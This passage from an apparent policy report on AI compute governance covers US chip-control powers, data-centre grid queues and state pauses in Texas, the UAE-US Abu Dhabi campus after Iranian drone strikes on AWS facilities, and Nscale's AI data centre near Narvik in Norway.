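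Governments could also abuse the controls. The Chip Security Act would let the US government record the location and user of chips in other countries without telling those countries anything about chips in America. If officials later gained the power to switch chips off, they could use it to win a trade dispute or punish a critic. According to Lau and colleagues, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors in November to reinstate Jensen Huang, which gives some reason for caution. A government so involved in the affairs of the main chip supplier would struggle to convince others that it was a neutral regulator.

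Such powers could also weaken American control. A country that feared the United States might switch off its chips would have a strong reason to buy Chinese ones, even if they were inferior, and the United States would then have no control over the data centres that used them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists this kind of move away from American suppliers among the risks, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets.

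The paper proposes five safeguards:

- Leave out small amounts of AI compute and computers that aren't used for AI.
- Use monitoring methods that protect privacy.
- Control compute only where the risk is serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
- Review regularly which technologies need control.
- Limit regulators' powers by law and give people fair procedures for challenging decisions.

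The first would protect most researchers and small companies, but if better algorithms eventually let someone build a dangerous model with only one rack, a regulator will have to either monitor small users or let such models go unchecked. The second depends partly on technology that still needs research. The last matters most for the danger of abuse, but a government that controlled the chips alone could later weaken its own laws. The paper also proposes an arrangement that would be harder to undo, in which several parties would share control of the most dangerous training runs and none could start one without the others' consent. These parties could be rival governments, which would reduce the risk that one of them used the system for its own ends, but each could then also block a run that the rest considered safe.

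The June text of the Chip Security Act contains some checks on officials, including public consultation and regular reports to Congress. It also requires the Commerce Department to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when considering stronger mechanisms. But it gives foreign owners no specific right to challenge the department's records about their chips, and it gives other governments no say in how the department uses that information.

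## Texas and the limits on building in the United States

Neither the November rule on rentals nor the Chip Security Act covers chips installed in the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had 75 percent of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. These figures cover only large clusters.

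American cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, and they need no export licence to install chips at home. According to Brookings, the wait for electricity at a new site in the United States is also among the shortest in the world. But developers now want more power than American grids can quickly deliver, and many residents don't want data centres near them. If either problem gets bad enough, developers may build abroad. Texas, the country's fastest-growing data centre market, has both problems.

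### The largest American sites

The five largest sites in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of November 2026 are all American, and the third largest by power, Stargate Abilene, is in Texas. The order changes quickly. At the start of that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle in Indiana first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power, 300 fewer than at the end of the month. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

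The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and every record holder Epoch AI lists is in the United States. The biggest project it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 megawatts that year, a Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 1,632.

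### How a data centre gets connected

A developer first applies for a number of megawatts at a specific site. Texas tightened this step in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Large applicants must now prove they control the site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept being cut off in an emergency (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

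The grid operator then simulates the network at peak demand with the new site added. If a power line or transformer would overload, the operator estimates the cost of the required upgrade. A developer that still wants to go ahead gets a second estimate, for the physical connection, and then signs an agreement. The utility starts building the upgrades only after that, and the site can't draw its full power until they are finished.

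Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) gives a median of 34 months from requesting a grid connection to signing an agreement, for agreements signed in 2023. That figure probably comes mainly from power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue to data centres. Part of the delay arises because, if a developer withdraws, the grid operator may have to redo later studies that assumed the developer's upgrades would exist. After one such restudy, the upgrade costs for a wind farm that was already running rose from $33.5 million to $99 million.

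The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that supplies 90 percent of the state's electricity, used to study each project separately. In June 2026 the state approved studying them in groups instead, so that one project's withdrawal matters less (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The first group, Batch Zero, is for projects of 75 megawatts or more, and its results are due by 9 April 2027.

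### Why most of the 474 gigawatts won't be built

By late July 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had more than 1,800 projects in its connection queue, with requests totalling 474 gigawatts. Demand on the grid reached a record 91 gigawatts on 22 July, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026).

Data centres accounted for about 90 percent of the requests, or roughly 427 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the costs used earlier, building everything in the Texas queue would take more than $10 trillion, which is over ten times what Epoch AI thinks the world could spend on AI chips and data centres in 2027.

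The queue is long because a place in it has cost little and could be worth a lot. Developers apply before they have customers, and some apply in several places for one project. Long waits encourage more speculative requests, which make the waits longer. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72 percent of the connection requests made since 2000. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

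In September ERCOT sorted the large projects into provisional groups, which The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* lists.

| Group | Projects | Power requested (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Already studied enough to connect | 204 | 66.4 |
| To be studied in Batch Zero | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The total is a little over 474 gigawatts, probably because ERCOT counted on a different date or by different rules. The most advanced group asked for more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in 2025, so even that group probably includes projects that will be late, smaller than planned or never built.

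Charging more for a place in the queue should discourage speculation. Under draft rules from the summer, a developer that withdrew would have got back only 20 percent of what remained of its deposit, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Such a small refund would deter weak applications, but it would also give developers already in the queue a reason not to withdraw.

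### Governor Abbott's two pauses

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data centre seeking a connection before approving any more. In his letter to the regulators (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), he blamed data centres that had ignored a state survey on water and power. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 companies had answered it. The audit also covers tax breaks, on-site generation, noise and ownership.

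ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero the same day and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. The order didn't apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) stresses that the order was not a moratorium on development.

But sites with their own gas turbines still need air pollution permits. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete, which blocked the main way to avoid the first pause. The second pause ended in mid-November, when the governor's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information. SpaceX appears to have received the first permit afterwards, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to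 FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, although some news reports said the whole freeze was over. A developer with its own turbines could therefore go ahead in early December, while one that needed the grid had to wait. This reduces the strain on the grid but encourages developers to burn gas on site.

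The audit has had a much higher response rate than the earlier survey, presumably because a company that refuses to answer can lose its grid connection. ERCOT sent questions to 461 data centres, and KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent had responded by 3 December. Only six projects had agreed to make their answers public. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later.

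The next governor's policies may supersede all this. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, takes office on 19 January and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules.

The pauses don't seem to have stopped the state's largest AI site. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. Any damage to Texas will show up later, in projects that companies delay or take elsewhere. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, expects the questions about finances and ownership to deter some developers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026).

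### Burning gas on site

When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. xAI planned to switch to grid power once the utility finished its upgrades and to keep the turbines as backup. Works in Progress says 62 percent of data centres are considering some form of off-grid power.

The cost of idle chips explains why. A site that draws one gigawatt all year at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price for American households, would spend $1.4 billion on electricity, or about $117 million a month. At the $38 billion per gigawatt used earlier, its servers and networking would cost about $25 billion. If they last five years, each idle month wastes about $420 million. Even at three times the household price, power would cost less than waiting.

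On-site generation also has limits. Brookings notes that turbines and gas supplies are both scarce, so a developer who avoids the wait for a grid connection may still have to wait for turbines. Grid power is also more reliable and usually cheaper, and a site that never connects has to buy spare turbines in case some fail. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt site running all year would emit about 3.5 million tonnes. It would also expose its neighbours to other exhaust gases.

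Some developers combine the two approaches. The power company NRG plans a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant alongside a Texas data centre that would still connect to the grid, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026). The plant could add to the state's supply, but the project still has to get through ERCOT's Batch Zero process.

### Why communities want to stop building

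New York began a year-long halt on similar data centre projects in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Some counties elsewhere have moratoria, and Brookings reports that bills for statewide moratoria have bipartisan support in several states. Opponents object to the electricity and water that data centres use, their effect on power bills, the land they take up and how few jobs they create. Residents in Texas also complain about noise and light.

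The objection about jobs has some merit. Kern reports that Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. The city's sales tax revenue through May was 34 percent higher than a year earlier, but rents have risen by nearly half, which helps landlords and hurts tenants who don't work on the project.

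Data centres' effect on power bills is harder to judge. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that higher household bills are a legitimate concern but blames the rules for sharing grid costs, not data centres' demand. Evidence from PJM, the largest US grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey, partly supports this. Its electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure future generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress says the 2025 bill would have been 63 percent lower if PJM had connected 30 percent of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more. But a slow queue raises costs more when demand is growing fast, so the data centres and the rules are probably both responsible.

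In June, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission of Texas to make data centres pay the full cost of the grid infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The commission's staff have proposed a standard contract with a minimum bill based on the power each site reserves. This would protect households from paying for lines to a data centre that uses less power than it reserved. The state's sales tax exemption for data centres could still cost it up to $3.2 billion over two years.

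### The case for building at home

IFP, an American think tank, argues that US intelligence agencies have far more resources than their foreign counterparts and can respond to cyberattacks on sites in the United States. American courts and regulators can also exercise authority over a domestic site without asking a host government, which would matter if Congress wanted inspectors to check a training run. An American site is also much farther from a war zone than some foreign alternatives.

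Building a data centre in the United States mainly removes the risk that a foreign government will seize, search or shut down the site, or fail to defend it. A hacker anywhere can still attack a data centre in Texas, and an employee can still steal model weights from it.

That protection matters most for training and for unreleased models. The choice is harder for serving customers abroad, because a data centre near them needs a copy of the weights.

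People living near data centres put up with noise, exhaust and higher rents, while the whole country shares the security benefits. Developers could afford to compensate their neighbours better. Oracle says Abilene will collect about $30 million a year after the tax discount, which is less than 0.1% of the campus's expected cost of more than $40 billion.

### A ceiling, or delay and a higher price?

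The United States may well run short of power for a few years. McKinsey's *Powering AI* says a short-term shortfall is likely. ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, and PJM couldn't buy enough future capacity in 2025. Anthropic says a patchwork of regulations delays new data centres, power stations and power lines by years.

But much of the existing system sits idle outside the hours of peak demand. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A data centre that reduced its demand or ran its own generators during those peaks could connect before the utility finished every upgrade. It would lose some computing time, but much less than if it waited years for a full connection.

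So far, difficulty getting power has mostly delayed American AI developers and raised their costs. They have still kept breaking the record for the largest site, and electricity is cheap enough compared with chips that they can pay more to get it sooner. Power may be a bigger obstacle by 2030. IFP argues that staying at the frontier will probably take five-gigawatt clusters by then, each more than twice the size of the largest site in Epoch AI's data for 2028. A developer that couldn't build one in time would have to link several sites.

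Moratoria differ from other limits because developers can't get around them by spending more. A ban in one state mostly moves construction to another. If Texas followed New York, and other large states followed Texas, the places that still welcomed data centres might not have enough power for all the projects, and sites abroad would become much more attractive. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, already presents the United Arab Emirates as such an alternative, because state-backed companies there plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together.

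## The Abu Dhabi campus and the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

American developers who can't get power quickly at home have an alternative near Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus there for AI data centres. Less than ten months later, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and the UAE has since been redesigning the campus.

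### What the two governments agreed

The UAE-US AI Campus is the whole 5-gigawatt project, originally planned for a single site of about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster within it, and its first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. The National points out that everything beyond Stargate UAE exists only as a plan.

The table converts these sizes into computing power, assuming that the announced figures are IT power and that each megawatt supports 1,200 H100-equivalents, the ratio at several of the largest American sites in late 2026.

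| | Power | H100-equivalents | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 240,000 | A sixth of Colossus 2 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 1.2 million | Four fifths of Colossus 2 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 6 million | 30 percent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025 |

The chips in the first 200 megawatts could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if they used eight-bit numbers and ran at 40 percent of peak speed. That is three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so even this part of the project could train a frontier model.

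G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, is building the campus and will operate it with American partners. Its partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the agreement reserves the computing power for the biggest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The UAE also promised to stop anyone diverting the technology and to help check who the customers are. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American chips.

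### How the chip licences changed

The agreement itself didn't license any chip exports. In late 2025 the US government approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the American think tank CSIS.

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. Its rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets approved recipients there import advanced AI chips without a licence:

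- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and Core42, its cloud business, until 6 April 2027.

Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that G42 and Core42 have until the April deadline to either become American companies or apply to stay on the list. A shipment is exempt from licensing only if every user of the chips is an approved recipient, and other controls on dangerous uses and users still apply.

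The rule came after the UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. G42 plans to bring in American investors as majority owners, according to the same article. It also describes a possible conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

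Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern country has this status, so Humain still depends on licences. The US government no longer gets to examine each shipment to an approved company in the UAE. It keeps some control over G42 through the April deadline, and BIS has an export control officer in the country.

### Whether the first 200 megawatts are running

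There is no clear public evidence that the first part of Stargate UAE was running by early December 2026. An executive at a state AI company said work "never stopped" during the war and the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. But at the end of October, The National still described progress as unclear.

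OpenAI already runs models on GPUs in the UAE. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which these models help officials check food imports against the rules. The pilot uses the GPUs for inference. The announcement didn't say where in the country they are, so they may be in an older data centre.

The rating agency S&P expects the companies to complete the rest of the gigawatt over the next three years, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026).

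### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February and killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. According to 404 Media, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said on 1 March that "objects" had hit one of its UAE data centres and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power. AWS confirmed that drones were the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption, according to The Stack.

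Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune (2026) reported that AWS described structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

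AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. The third kept running, but some of its services relied on the damaged zones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

Businesses, banks and government bodies lost services, as The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports. AWS told affected customers to restore their systems from distant backups and move their work out of the Middle East, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. AWS services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

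These were ordinary cloud data centres, and there is no evidence that anyone was training a frontier model there. But AI data centres have the same weak points. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, without hitting the chips.

### The threat to Stargate and the redesign

Later in March, the Revolutionary Guards declared facilities linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets. The 18 included Oracle and Cisco, both partners in Stargate UAE, according to 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed what they said was its location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already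 attacked.

In September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Stargate UAE is expected to go ahead with extra protection from air attack, but the other 4 gigawatts will probably go to several sites around the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The designs also include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete.

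Reuters based its report on six unnamed sources and couldn't establish how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that Iran could target data centres and AI facilities across the region if the conflict resumed.

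### What dispersal costs

A cluster spread over several sites is harder to destroy, but each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. If each generator supplies 100 megawatts and every site keeps one spare, a single 1-gigawatt site would need 11 generators, while five 200-megawatt sites would need 15. The UAE is building a $980 million, 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. At the same cost per megawatt, the four extra generators would cost about $400 million, or about 1 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI's cost model gives for a 1-gigawatt data centre.

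Delay could cost more than the equipment. At the figures used earlier for Texas, a gigawatt of idle servers wastes about $420 million a month. If the redesign delayed a gigawatt of computing by one month, the delay would cost as much as the generators.

Cooling is the main difficulty with putting a data centre underground. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a 200-megawatt site inside a mountain has to remove nearly 200 megawatts of heat. That takes pipes or shafts to the surface and large cooling units outside, which a drone can still hit.

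For training, the problem is the distance between sites. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, roughly 200 kilometres from the site near Al Dhafra. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 1 millisecond to cover that distance, about eight times the delay that Epoch AI allowed for each layer of a model in its 2030 forecast, so chips at different sites couldn't work efficiently on the same layer. Each site could instead train its own copy of the model on different data and combine its results with the others' after every batch.

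That requires very fast links. A model with a trillion weights, stored as sixteen-bit numbers, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending that much data over a link of 10 terabits per second takes 1.6 seconds. If the sites finish a batch faster than that, the chips have to wait. The developer can install more fibre, or combine results less often and risk the model learning less from each batch.

Dispersal hampers inference much less than training, because a small group of chips can run a whole copy of the model without contacting another site. Dispersal therefore makes the campus relatively more attractive for serving customers than for training.

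### The case for building in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf projects, such as Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute and the research firm SemiAnalysis, cite energy, capital, speed and the need to keep the region out of China's reach.

The UAE has cheap energy but not 5 gigawatts of spare electricity. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used 3. At full load, Stargate UAE would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year and the whole campus about 44, a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption. The government is adding supply quickly. Besides the gas plant, a $6.1 billion project will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027. These two plants could supply Stargate UAE, but not the rest of the campus.

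Construction also costs less in the UAE, averaging $11 million per megawatt for 2026 to 2030, compared with $13 million in North America, according to the Khaleej Times article. On a gigawatt, the difference is $2 billion, or about 5 percent of the total cost including chips. Opening five months earlier would be worth about the same, so speed may matter more to a developer than cheap construction. The UAE can build faster because its state-backed companies plan power and data centres together.

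Gulf governments also have money to invest. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). This money doesn't have to pay for data centres in the Gulf. The UAE is already helping to fund Stargate in America, though partly to get chips for itself.

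A site in Abu Dhabi can also respond faster to users in the region. The Commerce Department notes that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. A signal takes at least 130 milliseconds to travel by fibre from Mumbai to Virginia and back, compared with about 20 milliseconds to Abu Dhabi and back. The shorter delay could improve a spoken conversation with a model, but it hardly matters for a task that takes minutes. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also require companies to store some data domestically, which is a better reason to build locally.

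The strategic argument for supplying chips to the Gulf states is that they will build data centres anyway and could turn to China if the United States refuses. CSIS accepts that China is a viable alternative. Chinese chips are less advanced, but China restricts their export less and leads in models whose weights are public. Supplying American chips gives Washington a say over who uses the data centres, and G42 has already sold its holdings in Chinese technology under US pressure.

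China would struggle to equip a project of this size soon, though, since even Alibaba has sought large numbers of American chips. Refusing to sell American chips to the Gulf would therefore probably delay its data centres for several years, until Chinese suppliers could replace American ones.

### Four risks

Critics, including Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, worry that data centres abroad could be attacked, that their hosts would gain leverage, that chips could be diverted and that authoritarian governments could carry out surveillance. Brookings considers the risks of building abroad most serious at sites that develop frontier models, which handle both training and the inference that researchers use for experiments.

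| Risk | Training a frontier model | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Unreleased weights, training data and methods | Weights of the models in use |
| Foreign jurisdiction | The host could inspect or stop a run | The host could demand customers' data or change the service |
| Dependence on the host | A large cluster is slow to replace | Other sites can take over if they have spare chips |
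| Physical attack | Loss of the cluster, with most progress saved elsewhere | Immediate outage |

#### Theft

Foreign intelligence services, criminals and employees could try to steal from a data centre. They might also sabotage or alter a model, which could do more harm than theft if nobody noticed. A developer can limit the loss by training its newest models at home and serving only older ones from Abu Dhabi.

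Chips can also be stolen, and earlier US administrations worried that advanced technology would leak from the UAE to China. According to Brookings, separate GPUs such as the H100 and H200 are small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's much larger chips are far harder to steal. Theft and illicit rentals both become harder if American cloud companies run the data centres and check their customers. There is no public evidence of either at the new campus, but hardly any of it has opened.

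#### Foreign jurisdiction

Any host government has legal powers over a data centre, but they are harder to resist in the UAE because the man in charge of national security also controls G42, the company building the campus. A contract with G42 therefore offers little protection from the state. If American investors bought most of G42, American law would be easier to apply to it, but the buildings and staff would still be in Abu Dhabi.

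The UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies", in which foreign companies and governments would keep their data under their own laws. This could make it clearer which law applies in a dispute, but in a crisis they would still depend on the host country to respect the arrangement.

The concern about surveillance applies mainly to inference. According to CSIS, police in Abu Dhabi and Dubai already use AI systems called Falcon Eye and Oyoon to recognise faces and analyse behaviour in footage from thousands of cameras. Better chips and models could help them identify critics of the government, and the July rule lets UAE agencies import chips without a licence. A pilot that checks food imports doesn't raise this concern. To prevent abuse, an American supplier would need to know what the agencies were using its models for and be willing to refuse a powerful customer and investor.

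#### Dependence on the host

Brookings compares the danger of putting important clusters in the Gulf to the world's reliance on chipmaking in Taiwan. The clusters would give the host country leverage in a dispute, and they might oblige the United States to promise to defend them.

The industry as a whole won't depend on the Gulf if current forecasts hold. S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to add 2 to 3 gigawatts by 2030, which would be less than 2 percent of the world's IT power, while the United States and Canada account for 70 percent of new capacity. Large projects could raise the Gulf's share. Humain alone could reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034.

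A single developer could depend on the Gulf much more. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, so losing a 1-gigawatt site would hurt it even after several years of growth, especially in the middle of a training run. The UAE also depends on the United States for new chips, without which its data centres will fall behind. This mutual dependence discourages both sides from breaking the agreement while relations are good, but it would also make a serious dispute more damaging.

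#### Physical attack

Developers regularly save a training run's progress and can keep copies in another country, so they might lose only hours or days of computation in an attack. Replacing the chips would be a bigger problem, because buyers in a shortage may wait a year or more. Judging by the strikes on AWS, inference customers would lose service at once, and those with backups elsewhere could recover if another site had room for them.

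Attackers can also cut off a data centre without hitting it. In 2024 four cables in the Red Sea were cut, which disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The Houthis, a Yemeni group allied with Iran, denied responsibility. A cluster training a model on its own could carry on through such an outage, but one that served distant customers might lose many of them.

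Brookings warns that bunkers, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop a long series of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. The redesign's extra sites would also help only if Iran couldn't hit several at once. In the earlier strikes, Iran disabled two of the three zones over which AWS had spread its UAE service.

The financial advantage of building in the UAE looks small beside this risk. A gigawatt of servers and networking costs about $25 billion. An 8 percent chance of losing all of it to an attack during its lifetime would cancel the $2 billion saved on construction. Nobody can estimate the probability with much confidence, but after March 2026 a developer can't assume it is close to zero.

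### Which predictions the war tested

The war soon proved the critics right about physical attacks. Shortly before it began, CSIS warned that Iran and its allies could target data centres as they had targeted pipelines and refineries, citing the 2019 drone strikes that disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The war also damaged the Gulf states' long-standing claim to be safe havens for investment. Daniel Benaim, a Biden administration official responsible for the region, called it an "economic earthquake" for them.

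Supporters were right that the UAE would side with the United States when it had to choose. That makes it less likely to help China get American chips, though a military ally can still fail to catch smugglers. However, the Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*, a partisan account from an Iranian newspaper, argues that the UAE made its technology projects into targets by hosting American forces. The threats against Stargate UAE suggest that Iran's commanders shared this view. Closer military ties with Washington may therefore help keep the chips from Chinese buyers, but they also make the chips more exposed to Iranian drones.

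The war also provided some evidence about the UAE's leverage. The UAE had sought easier access to chips since the Biden administration and received it only after helping in the war. It gained that access by being useful to Washington rather than by threatening to withhold computing power. Critics can reasonably reply that the threat would become more credible once American developers relied on several gigawatts of data centres there.

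The risks of weight theft, diversion from the campus and interference by the host remain untested, because they would matter most at a large cluster running a frontier model and there is no sign that the UAE has one yet. The protected sites are also untested. But American companies haven't abandoned the project. OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, less than a month after Rezaei's warning, including one to sell its models across the UAE for five years.

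## Norway, the European Union and building in allied democracies

A developer that wants cheap foreign electricity without the threat of Iranian drones could build in an allied democracy. Norway, a NATO member, has cheap electricity, and in early December 2026 Nscale, a British cloud company, was building a large AI data centre there, near the Arctic port of Narvik. In the European Union, governments plan to help pay for up to seven "AI gigafactories", but at that point the EU hadn't yet chosen anyone to build one.

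### The data centre near Narvik

OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced the project as Stargate Norway in July 2025. They planned to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026, with 230 megawatts at first and 520 later, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* If the 230 megawatts are IT power, and each megawatt supports as much compute as it does at the largest American sites, the first stage would hold about 276,000 H100-equivalents, a little under a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power.

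The main customer has changed since then. Nscale says that two months after the announcement, it and Aker signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement with Microsoft for capacity at Narvik. The investment research firm Sacra puts that contract at 52,000 GPUs. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs there from 2027. The Stargate name seems to have disappeared, but OpenAI told ITPro that it was still going ahead in Norway and would get its compute through Microsoft.

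That may be why accounts still differ on who the customer is. In September, Fenstad (2026) named OpenAI in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, while The Next Web (2026) named Microsoft. Microsoft rents the chips from Nscale, and OpenAI may use some of them as Microsoft's customer.

Nscale and Aker developed the site through a joint venture. Nscale took full ownership of the venture in March 2026, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. Nscale has since formed a company with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

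In May Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in loans for the site from four banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency. The lenders may provide the same amount again for another 115 megawatts, but haven't committed. At the $38 billion per gigawatt used earlier, a 230-megawatt site would cost about $8.7 billion including chips, so the two loans together would cover less than a fifth of that.

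Construction is running late. Fenstad reports that the builder, Hent, has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, has started work and plans to finish in 2027. These contracts cover less than half of the first stage, though Nscale may have other contractors. There is no public sign that any of the chips were running by early December.

Nscale also depends heavily on Microsoft, whose contracts make up as much as $43.8 billion of its $103 billion in orders, according to Kalia's *Microsoft will not expand Texas data center deal with UK's Nscale*. Microsoft recently withdrew from an Nscale site in England and turned down an option to expand in Texas, but neither decision affects its contracts at Narvik.

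### Why Norway has cheap power and London has a long wait

Northern Norway produces more hydropower than its small population needs, and the power lines to the south can carry only part of the surplus. Producers therefore have to sell much of it cheaply nearby. Nscale's contracts set a price of 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a European average of 10, according to Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026), which cites TIME.

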